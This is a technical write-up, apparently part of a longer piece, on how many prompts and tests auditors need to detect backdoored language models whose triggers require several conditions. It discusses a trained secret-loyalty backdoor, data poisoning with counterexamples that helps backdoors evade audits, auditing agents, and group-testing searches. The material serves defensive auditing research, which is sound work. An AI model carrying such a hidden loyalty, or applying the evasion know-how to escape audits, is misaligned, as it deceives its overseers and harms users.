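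Miller explains the limit by splitting the variance of an average score into a part between questions and a part within each question, and extra answers reduce only the latter. In his example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for AI graders. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from that on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated answers can give a precise estimate of the first, but an auditor looking for B needs to know the second.

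Messing (2026) tested this choice in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then for different wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. This suggests that an auditor should vary the subject of the prompts before the wording. For example, fifty paraphrases of one question about housing policy will all miss a backdoor that requires a claim to hold a federal post.

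Repeated sampling is more useful when the behaviour is rare even after the right prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. If a backdoor fires only once in a thousand answers after its trigger is complete, a second answer to the same prompt is almost as useful as an answer to a new one, and the auditor doesn't have to write another prompt.

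Repeating a prompt is never worth more than trying a new one if new prompts are equally likely to contain B. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate from one prompt is a poor guide to others. The five models they tested were ordinary released ones, and all of them gave harmful answers when prompts were repeated enough times. An auditor who repeats a prompt 10,000 times and sees one bad answer has therefore probably found ordinary misbehaviour rather than a backdoor.

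### How often real test prompts contain the missing condition

The case with no B at all is arguably artificial. Real prompts mention jobs, places, dates and many other things, so a large test set may well contain B by accident. Whether it does so often enough depends on q. With a baseline rate of zero, the auditor needs nq to be at least 3/r, or about 4.3 prompts with B on average when r is 0.7. Three such prompts would be enough if that number were guaranteed, but it varies by chance, so the average has to be higher.

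The eight public test sets in Kaur's review have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If an auditor added A to every prompt in one of them, B would have to occur in at least 1.7% of the prompts in the smallest set, 0.8% in AdvBench or 0.2% in the largest. With a third condition, B and C would each have to occur in about 9% of AdvBench or 4.5% of the largest set. For a two-condition trigger, a baseline rate of 1% raises the share of the largest set that must contain B from 0.2% to about 1.9%, even with a second arm of the same size.

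The objection therefore holds when the second condition is a common feature. Many test prompts probably contain a number or ask for a list, so testing the first condition alone would reveal a backdoor that also needs one of these features. The objection fails when the second condition is a claim to work at the Department of Justice, unless the auditor has a special reason to include that claim. An auditor who can list plausible second conditions could add them on purpose, and designs that vary many conditions at once use this idea.

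Public test sets are also less varied than their size suggests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A feature that appears in 1% of real conversations may thus be much rarer in a test set, or missing, so the auditor has to estimate q from the test prompts themselves.

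## An audit experiment with two conditions

Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor into their models that has two conditions, that the user holds extreme views and that one particular politician benefits. A model should answer normally if the user is only frustrated, or is an extremist who supports someone else. They audited the backdoor with five different amounts of prior knowledge. Their experiment makes it possible to check the calculations against real models.

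They fine-tuned the open chat model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training data for these three main models included counterexamples, which are conversations that meet only some of the conditions and get a normal answer. They trained a fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, without counterexamples. An AI judge marked how each model behaved in conversations that were not in the training data.

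### How selective the trigger is

Lamerton and Roger report two measures of selectivity. Activation selectivity is the share of conversations in which the model behaves normally when the user's views don't meet the trigger condition. They measured it on 200 conversations, 100 in which the user has no extreme views and 100 in which the user has extreme views but wants to act against the politician. Principal selectivity is the share of conversations in which the model behaves normally when an extremist supports one of eight other politicians. They measured it on 100 conversations.

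| Model | Firing rate with both conditions | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main models | 69.5–70% | 97.5–98.5% | 99–100% |
| 7B without counterexamples | 77% | 78% | 81% |

The main 7B model showed the behaviour in 3 of the 200 conversations with the wrong views. At that partial firing rate of 1.5%, an auditor needs 199 such conversations for 95% power if a clean model never gives such an answer. But with only three hits, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the auditor could need anywhere from about 70 to nearly 600 conversations. If a clean model gave such answers 0.5% of the time, the auditor would need about 2,100 conversations with each model to show that 1.5% is higher.

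Without counterexamples, the partial firing rate was 22%, and 13 conversations would be enough. That average hides large differences between the ways in which a conversation can fall short of the full trigger:

| Conversation | Firing rate, 7B without counterexamples | Conversations for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views that favour the politician | 77% | 3 |
| Extreme views against the politician | 39% | 7 |
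| Extreme views that favour another politician | 19% | 15 |
| No extreme views | 5% | 59 |

The last column again assumes a baseline rate of zero. The 19% is probably too high, because the judge was wrong about 3 of the 10 positives of this kind that Lamerton and Roger checked by hand. They estimate the true rate at about 13%, which would raise the required number of conversations to 22.

This model seems to have learned to react to extreme talk for or against the politician. It also reacted to politicians who resembled him. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one of the other politicians and in none of 11 about another. An auditor could therefore expose the behaviour by naming the wrong politician, as long as he was similar enough to the right one. This would rarely work with the three main models, since each showed the behaviour in at most one of the 100 conversations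 about other politicians.

In an earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger reported an activation selectivity of only 73% for a 7B model trained with counterexamples. A partial firing rate of 27% would cut the number of conversations needed from 199 to 10. Because two measurements of the same design differ this much, an auditor should not plan around a single published figure.

### What the auditors knew and what they tried

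At the lowest level of knowledge, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second level, the auditor also knows that a model can be secretly loyal to someone. At the third level, the auditor also knows the activation condition, and at the fourth, knows instead which politician the model is loyal to. At the top level, the auditor knows both, which Lamerton and Roger consider unrealistic.

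Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques with fixed prompts at each level. In interrogation, they asked the model outright whom it was loyal to, when, and what it did about it. In two other techniques, they wrote the opening of the model's answer, either as a plain statement or as private notes, and let the model continue. In another, they dropped the chat format and gave the model an unfinished sentence about its loyalty. In the last, they had the model write the user's messages as well as its own answers. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level. An AI judge marked the answers, and Lamerton and Roger then read the ones it had marked positive and rejected about a third of them.

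The table pools the five techniques, so each percentage comes from 150 answers.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives exist | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

For individual techniques, the rate ranged from 0% to 17% when the auditor knew only the politician. When the auditor knew both conditions, the highest rate was 33%, from interrogating the 32B model. The untrained models produced no hits at any level.

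If a single technique gets no hits in 30 answers, the upper bound on its success rate is 9.5%, and a technique that works 5% of the time would miss all 30 times with 21% probability. Pooling the techniques lowers the bound to 2.0%, but that bound applies only to their average success rate and holds only if the answers are independent. Across the three models, however, knowing the politician produced 21 hits in 450 answers, while knowing the activation condition produced none in 450, a difference too large for chance to explain well.

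The marking rule may explain part of it. To count as a revelation, an answer had to name the politician, give the right activation condition and describe the right behaviour. An auditor who knows who the politician is can put his name in the question, but one who knows only the activation condition needs the name to appear in the model's answer.

### Knowing a condition and creating it

Most of the fixed prompts mention the trigger without satisfying it. For example, a prompt that asks whether the model is loyal to a politician doesn't present the user as an extremist who wants to help him. These techniques mainly test whether the model will disclose its backdoor, so their results don't measure the power of a single-condition test.

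Petri, the automated auditing agent, comes closer to such a test because it can play the extremist over several messages. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times on each model at each level. When its instructions included both conditions, they found the behaviour in 40% of the transcripts for the 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B and 40% for the 32B. These rates are well below the roughly 70% in the test conversations, which resembled the models' training data.

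The gap was much wider in three other 7B models, for which Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of chats.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Firing rate in test conversations | Hits in 20 Petri audits with both conditions known |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 |

If Petri had met both trigger conditions in every audit of the 12.5% model, and the firing rate had stayed at 61.5%, the probability of 20 misses would have been about five in a billion. The hit rate per audit is the share of audits that meet both conditions multiplied by the firing rate. No hits in 20 audits gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the hit rate, so Petri probably met both conditions in fewer than a quarter of its audits, even though its instructions described them.

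Lamerton and Roger conclude that their fine-tuning produced an especially narrow behaviour, meaning that the trigger the model learned has more conditions than its description does. One possible extra condition is evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's probe. The instructions for auditors who know only the activation condition mention such evidence, and a scripted extremist may not provide it.

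An auditor who knows one condition still depends on the background frequency of the other. Suppose audits with the right politician succeed half the time, as they did for the 7B model. If Petri is given only the activation condition, it must pick the right politician in at least 28% of audits for 20 audits to give 95% power. The instructions don't make any one politician that likely.

### Telling trained models from untrained ones

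Petri also rates each transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as "concerning". Unless the auditor knew both conditions, trained and untrained models received similar ratings. In their earlier write-up, with five audits per level, Lamerton and Roger found that untrained models often scored as high as trained ones or higher. They suggest the counterexamples made the trained models more cautious.

Even when both conditions are known, the behaviour does not prove that a model has the backdoor, because the untrained 1.5B model also showed it at a rate of 70%. The hidden behaviour is helping users with something they ask for, and a weak model often does that under pressure. In one transcript, the untrained model made lawful suggestions, then harmful ones after Petri replied that the lawful ones were too slow and too weak.

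Twenty audits per model can reveal only large differences. If the untrained 7B model had a rate of 20%, an auditor would need about 50 audits of each model to distinguish that from the trained model's 50% with 95% power.

Changing the politician gives a control that doesn't need an untrained model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed prompts on the 7B model with both conditions stated, using 50 answers per politician. The right name produced hits 18% of the time, and four other names produced them 4% to 8% of the time. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the right name and the closest alternative had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in favour of the right name would still occur about 12% of the time. In a similar comparison with Petri, the right politician stood out on three of the four ratings they examined. When the auditor knew only the politician, Petri's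 ratings did not separate him from the others. Lamerton and Roger propose repeating the comparison for every pair of candidate politician and candidate condition, but at about 20 audits per pair, even a moderately long list would require too many audits to be practical.

All these results come from one family of models and one kind of loyalty. Content filters kept the judge from marking some messages, mostly in conversations that met both conditions, so the true firing rates could be up to about 3.5 percentage points higher. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could train a loyalty that also fires reliably in unfamiliar conversations. Such a model would be more dangerous in use, but an auditor who knew both conditions would probably find it more easily.

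### Reading the training data

The most successful method in the study examines the training data, without prompting the model. Lamerton and Roger gave random conversations from the three diluted training sets to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The request did not mention a backdoor, a politician or a trigger.

A poisoned conversation contains both conditions and the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who reads it does not have to guess them, however many combinations are possible. But the auditor needs the training data. Customers who rent a model through an API do not have it, and people who download an open model usually don't either.

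| Poisoned share | Poisoned among conversations rated 5 | Sample for a 95% chance of a poisoned conversation | Sample for a 95% chance of one rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 (71%) | 23 | 59 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 47 | 99 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 95 | 299 |

The third column uses the formula for a single hit, with the poisoned share as p, and assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned conversation they read. The last column accounts for the monitor giving its top rating to only some of the poisoned conversations, and assumes that the monitor was run on 100 conversations from each set. The earlier write-up gives the sample size as 100 in one place and 200 in another. With 200, the figures in the last column would roughly double.

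Precision, the share of top-rated conversations that are poisoned, fell from 71% to 33% as poisoned conversations became rarer. The monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each set, so precision fell only because there were fewer poisoned ones to find. The percentages are very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 3 runs from 6% to 79%.

Low precision matters little when a person can read all the flagged conversations in a few minutes. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single poisoned conversation in which the model gives practical advice on political violence has no innocent explanation in fine-tuning data and should be enough to start a full investigation.

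The method is much harder to use at the scale of pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If those 250 were hidden among ten million documents, an auditor would have to sample about 120,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. A monitor could rate all ten million, but if it gave 2% of the harmless documents its top rating, it would flag about 200,000 of them along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

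### The trace that counterexamples leave

Counterexamples make a trigger harder to find by prompting. In the 7B models, the partial firing rate was 22% without counterexamples and 1.5% with them, which raises the number of conversations needed from 13 to 199. But each counterexample is another record the attacker has to place in the training data, where an auditor could notice it.

About 65% of the conversations in the main models' original training data showed the hidden behaviour. If the other 35% were all counterexamples, there were about 54 counterexamples for every 100 poisoned conversations. The poisoned shares in the table count only conversations that show the behaviour. If an attacker added counterexamples to the 3.125% set in the same ratio, about 4.8% of the data would come from the attack, and the sample needed to contain at least one attack record would fall from 95 to 61.

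Triggers with more conditions can leave a larger trace in the training data. For a trigger with k conditions, Huang and colleagues count 2ᵏ − 2 kinds of counterexample, one for each way that some but not all of the conditions can be present. If an attacker matched each poisoned record with one counterexample of every kind, a two-condition trigger would take three records instead of one, a three-condition trigger seven, and a five-condition trigger 31. An attacker may be able to use fewer, but some partial triggers might then still activate the backdoor.

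The simpler backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison also needed many training samples to become selective. After 896 samples it fired on every input with the trigger, but after about 1,000 it also fired on 21% of inputs without it. That rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. The political loyalty took about 60,000 samples to reach its firing rate of roughly 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour.

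A counterexample is harder to recognise than a poisoned conversation. An extremist asks for help on behalf of some other politician and the model refuses, which looks like good safety training. A monitor that rates each conversation separately for harm will probably let it pass. An auditor has to compare conversations to see the suspicious pattern, which is that many similar requests get opposite answers depending on who would benefit.

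In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to judge records in isolation. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, which contained no German, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The model apparently learned from the ordinary lists to connect German with the name instead of with the task.

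An auditor who read the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found only numbers, and one who trained a test model on them alone would have found no backdoor. Although this trigger has a single condition, the result also weakens the argument about the trace. Ordinary records of the same kind can serve as counterexamples, so an attacker may not need to add any. The records do have to be similar, since the model produced no German when general instruction data replaced the ordinary lists.

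When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every record, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers could remove or standardise features that mark where data came from, such as templates and tags, before combining datasets, but they have not tested this. Doing so would probably not help with a trigger like a user's political views, which are part of the conversation's content.

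## How many combinations there are to test

An auditor with no training data to read and no knowledge of the trigger can still list candidate conditions and test them together. From a list of d candidates, the number of combinations of k conditions is

C(d, k) = d! / [k! × (d − k)!],

which is close to dᵏ/k! when the list is long. A list of 1,000 candidates has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion quadruples.

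Testing each combination takes only a few prompts. If the backdoor fires 70% of the time when its conditions are met, three runs of the right combination will show the behaviour at least once 97.3% of the time. The table shows how long it takes to run every combination three times at 1,000 prompts a second.

| Candidates on the list | Order of the trigger | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
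| 30 | 5 | 142,506 | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | 25 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166 million | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 4 | 41 billion | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 2 | 1.25 billion | 43 days |
| 50,000 | 3 | 21 trillion | 2,000 years |

A customer who can send only ten prompts a second needs 42 hours to test the pairs from the 1,000-candidate list and 19 months to test the triples. If the firing rate drops to 10%, each combination needs 29 runs, and the triples take 56 days even at the faster speed.

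The length of the candidate list matters as much as the number of conditions. Testing every five-condition trigger from a list of 30 takes less time than testing every pair from a list of 1,000. The 50,000-candidate rows assume that the auditor suspects any token in the model's vocabulary. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, and testing every triple from the largest would take about 55,000 years. If the three tokens must also appear in a set order, every figure for triples is six times larger.

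An auditor can list every single-token condition from the vocabulary, but can't know whether a list of user roles, topics and situations is complete. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, name this as a basic limit of audits, which cover only scenarios the auditor can anticipate. Suppose each of the backdoor's conditions has an 80% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. Both conditions of a pair are on it 64% of the time, and all four conditions of a quadruple 41% of the time. If the backdoor never fires when only some of its conditions are met, no amount of testing from the list can raise the audit's power above those figures. A longer list would help, but doubling its length multiplies the number of quadruples by about 16.

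An auditor can shorten the search by assuming that a four-condition trigger takes one condition from each of four kinds, such as the user's role, the topic, the task and the date. With 250 candidates of each kind, this leaves 3.9 billion combinations to test instead of 41 billion, and the time falls from four years to about four and a half months. But the auditor will miss any trigger that has two conditions of the same kind.

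### False alarms among half a million tests

These times assume that a clean model never shows the behaviour. If it does so in 1% of runs, testing each pair once gives about 5,000 false hits and at most one real one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 499,500 pairs to 5%, the auditor tests each pair at a false-positive rate of 0.05/499,500, or about one in ten million. Ten runs per pair are enough if the auditor flags pairs with at least five hits. With a clean model, a pair reaches five hits about 2.4 times in 100 million, while the true pair reaches five 95% of the time.

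Retesting takes even fewer prompts. The auditor runs each pair three times and keeps every pair with at least one hit. About 14,800 false pairs survive, and the true pair survives with a probability of 97.3%. The auditor then runs each survivor on ten fresh prompts and flags any pair with four or more hits. The chance of any false alarm is about 3%, the power is 96%, and the second stage increases the number of prompts by only a tenth.

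The next table applies both methods to larger searches, with a firing rate of 70%, a baseline rate of 1%, power of at least 95% and at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

| Combinations | Runs of each, one stage | Time, one stage | Time, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 1,000 | 10 | 83 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Triples from 1,000 | 14 | 27 days | 6.5 days |
| Quadruples from 1,000 | 15 | 20 years | 4.6 years |
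| Triples from 50,000 | 19 | 12,500 years | 2,300 years |

Going from pairs to quadruples multiplies the number of combinations by about 83,000 but raises the runs needed for each only from 10 to 15. Each extra hit that the auditor requires makes a false alarm tens of times rarer, so a few more runs per combination can offset many more tests. The total number of runs therefore grows mainly because there are more combinations, and correcting for multiple tests adds little to it.

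The correction removes only false alarms that come from chance. Some pairs will consistently trigger the behaviour in a clean model, because ordinary models have many conditional behaviours, as Hughes and colleagues pointed out. If one pair in a thousand does this, about 500 pairs will pass every retest. The auditor then has to run those pairs on a clean model, if one is available, or read the answers and judge them.

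### Testing the most plausible combinations first

An auditor usually has some idea of what an attacker would want, and can test the most plausible combinations first instead of treating them all as equally likely. For example, a federal employee asking about policy is a more plausible target than a beekeeper asking about fonts. The number of prompts needed to reach the true combination then depends on its rank, not on the total number of combinations. If each pair is run three times and the true pair ranks 200th, testing up to and including that pair takes 600 prompts.

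The auditor can correct for multiple testing without deciding in advance how far down the ranking to go. One way is to test the combination at rank j at a false-positive rate of 0.05/[j(j + 1)], since these rates add up to no more than 0.05 however long the search lasts. At rank 200 and a baseline rate of 1%, running the combination nine times and flagging it if there are at least four hits meets this standard, with 97% power.

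If the auditor ranks the candidate conditions well, the number of conditions in the trigger hardly affects the running time. When all the true conditions are among the 20 most plausible candidates, the auditor has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples or 4,845 quadruples to test, and running every quadruple three times takes 15 seconds. But if each condition has only a 50% chance of being in the top 20, the list contains both conditions of a pair 25% of the time and all four conditions of a quadruple only 6% of the time. Testing only the top 20 saves years of computing, but it limits the audit's power by an amount that is hard to estimate, because it depends on how well the auditor's idea of a plausible trigger matches the attacker's choice.

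The model's answers can also guide a search. Kane and colleagues discuss an evolutionary search that Chowdhury and colleagues used to look for prompts that make open models misbehave. It found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to output false claims of having run code, although Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this on their own test prompts. Searches of this kind generally keep the highest-scoring prompts and vary them, so they need prompts near the trigger to score better than prompts far from it. With a perfect joint trigger, a prompt that meets only one condition scores no better than one that meets neither, so the scores can't guide the search until it happens on a prompt that meets both.

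Auditors who have access to the weights can still fail to find the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover hidden triggers, where searches that used the model's gradients reached a recall of about 16%, comparable to sampling random sentences. But if an auditor could use evidence from inside the model to identify one token of a three-token trigger, only pairs would be left to test, which would take 43 days instead of 2,000 years.

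### How well auditing agents guess

Researchers have measured this kind of guessing in auditing games, where the auditor investigates a model with a planted behaviour. Anthropic ran a blind game in 2025 with four teams of human researchers, and later studies gave the task to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report, a single agent solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would have done as well if the pooling had kept every success, so agents that guess in similar ways seem to add much less than the same number of independent agents would.

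In *AuditBench*, the largest test so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four models, using two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instructed to keep a ranked shortlist of hypotheses and test each one against prompts that differ in a single respect. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

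| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Opening the model's answers, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with contexts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, the second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had the same techniques but wrote its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, so most of the gain came from trying many different prompts. The gain was also concentrated in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1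 percentage points.

These rates are not power in the sense of a hypothesis test, because the instructions told the agent that a planted behaviour existed, every model had one, and wrong guesses were not penalised. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditor on a model with no planted behaviour, an ordinary Llama-70B. The auditor read the model's answers and was allowed to conclude that the model had no hidden quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor reached that conclusion only 8% of the time, and usually reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement instead. Under two other prompts it reached the right conclusion 49% and 53% of the time, so the false-positive rate was at least 47% under all three prompts.

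### Joint triggers in AuditBench

Two of the 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues studied come close to testing joint triggers, though none was designed for that purpose. One model invents citations when the subject is AI safety and the user asks for sources. Another, called Contextual Optimism, gives only positive feedback when the user is a researcher at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour only in scenarios that should bring it out, so it is unknown how often the behaviours appear when only some of their conditions are met.

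The agent rarely identified Contextual Optimism when it used only ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write user messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model had in effect supplied the rare condition. The other condition, a request for an opinion on some work or idea, is common enough for an auditor to include without thinking. This agrees with the earlier calculation that knowing one condition is enough when the second has a high background frequency, but it provides little evidence about triggers with two rare conditions.

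### Evidence that agents fail to use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with this plain version of the tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the version with a second model reliably brought out. In a blog post on the same work, Sheshadri and colleagues write that agents often called even a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. That might be enough to confirm a single pair of trigger conditions, but not to search among thousands of pairs.

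Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. They found the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but they found its concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

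The hardest step is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, the Petri summaries directly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery. A joint trigger makes this step harder because the auditor has to notice two features of a prompt and suspect that they matter together.

### Newer audits

Some recent results are much better, though on easier problems. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they did. The sample was also small, and zero false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

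Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own unusual behaviour. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. That lead may have nearly disappeared, because Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected an error in their training data, retrained the affected models and now report 58.0% for their best tool. The add-on gave a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models (89%), so the gap between tool and agent persists here too.

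A correct description may still leave out the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on nine models that comply with harmful requests only when those requests are in a cipher. It revealed the compliance at least once in seven of them but never mentioned a cipher. An auditor would have learned to look for compliance with harmful requests but would still have had to search for the trigger.

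Kane and colleagues avoid that search by testing candidate behaviours instead of candidate triggers. They fine-tune a small part of the model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, and measure how quickly the model learns it. In five pairs of models, the one that already had the behaviour behind a trigger learned it faster than its clean counterpart, even though the examples did not contain the trigger. The method therefore needs one test per suspected behaviour, however many conditions the trigger has. It also requires permission to fine-tune the model and a good guess about the behaviour. The five backdoored models all had the same single trigger condition, a statement that nobody would review the answers, so the method has not been tested on joint triggers.

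## Testing many conditions in one prompt

Testing half a million pairs separately is inefficient, because one prompt can meet many conditions at once. An auditor with 1,000 candidate conditions could write one long message from a user who claims to hold a federal post, lives in Ohio, has a dog, asks for a policy position, and so on through the list. If the conditions are compatible, and adding more of them never switches the backdoor behaviour off, this message satisfies every joint trigger that can be formed from the list, however many conditions the trigger requires. For a backdoor that fires 70% of the time, running the message three times gives 97.3% power. Testing the pairs separately takes about 1.5 million prompts to reach the same power.

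Neither assumption is safe in practice, but the ideal case shows how much an auditor stands to gain.

### Finding the pair by halving

If the full prompt triggers the backdoor, the auditor still doesn't know which conditions were necessary. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) gives a procedure that finds them one at a time. The auditor removes half of the remaining candidate conditions and tests the prompt again. If the behaviour stops, the removed half contains a necessary condition. If it continues, the auditor can discard that half permanently.

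Suppose there are eight candidate conditions. The user (1) has children, (2) lives in Ohio, (3) claims a federal post, (4) is learning English, (5) mentions a deadline, (6) asks for a policy position, (7) asks for a list and (8) has a dog. The trigger is 3 and 6 together, and the backdoor always fires when both are present.

| Test | Candidates in the prompt | Slanted answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
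| 1 | 1 to 8 | Yes | The list contains a whole trigger |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | No | At least one of 1 to 4 is necessary |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | Yes | 1 and 2 are not necessary |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | No | 3 is necessary |
| 5 | 3 | No | 3 needs a partner |
| 6 | 3, 7, 8 | No | At least one of 4, 5 and 6 is necessary |
| 7 | 3, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | 4 and 5 are not necessary, so 6 is |
| 8 | 3, 6 | Yes | Nothing else is necessary |

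Testing the pairs separately could take 28 tests instead of eight. The advantage grows quickly as the list gets longer. Halving 1,000 candidates ten times leaves one, so the auditor needs at most ten tests to find each condition. Including the test of the full prompt and a check after each condition, a pair takes at most 23 tests, a triple 34 and a quadruple 45. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can do much better, because each answer at best halves the number of possible pairs, and reducing 499,500 pairs to one takes at least 19 answers.

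If the backdoor doesn't always fire when triggered, the auditor can mistake a missed firing for a "no" and search the wrong half. If it fires 70% of the time, the auditor can run each test up to six times, stopping at the first hit. The search then takes at most 138 prompts, and the chance of any such mistake during the search is below 2%. If a clean model also shows the behaviour 1% of the time, the auditor can run each test ten times and count three or more hits as a "yes". This search takes 230 prompts, and the chance of a mistake is below 4%.

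### Group testing and hidden hypergraphs

This kind of search is a form of group testing, which goes back to a 1943 paper by Dorfman on finding the defective members of large populations. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) describes the standard problem, in which a tester has to find the faulty elements of a set and can ask only whether a chosen subset contains at least one of them.

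A joint trigger activates a backdoor only if the prompt contains all of its conditions. Angluin and Chen compare this to mixing chemicals in a test tube, where a reaction appears only if every member of some reacting group is present. In their terms, the candidate conditions are the vertices of a hypergraph, and each trigger is a hyperedge, a set of vertices that can have more than two members. The auditor has to learn the hidden hyperedges.

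Austhof and colleagues prove that finding hidden hyperedges is equivalent to group testing when there is only one hyperedge. If the auditor starts from the full prompt, the behaviour stops exactly when the omitted candidates include at least one trigger condition, so the omitted candidates act as the pool in a group test. One-at-a-time testing therefore works on a joint trigger if the auditor removes conditions from a prompt that triggers the behaviour, rather than adding them to one that doesn't. If the backdoor fires every time its conditions are met, removing 1,000 candidates one by one takes 1,000 tests, and omitting many at once takes far fewer.

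Halving also has a practical drawback, because the auditor must wait for each answer before writing the next prompt. To send all the prompts in one batch, the auditor can leave a random third of the candidates out of each. Whenever the behaviour appears, none of the omitted candidates can be necessary. If the trigger is a pair, one prompt clears a given harmless candidate with probability

1/3 × (2/3)² × r,

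because the prompt has to omit that candidate, keep both trigger conditions and fire. At r = 0.7 this is 10.4%, and 91 prompts clear all 998 harmless candidates with at least 95% probability. A missed firing merely wastes a prompt in this design. A false hit is more serious because it can clear a real condition, so the auditor should rerun any prompt that produced a hit.

A model may have more than one trigger. Angluin and Chen point out that the auditor can rule out further triggers only if every other combination has appeared in some prompt that did not produce the behaviour. Once the auditor has found one pair, two more prompts are enough in the ideal case. In the example, one contains everything except the federal post, and the other contains everything except the policy question. Any combination that lacks at least one of those two conditions is contained in one of these prompts.

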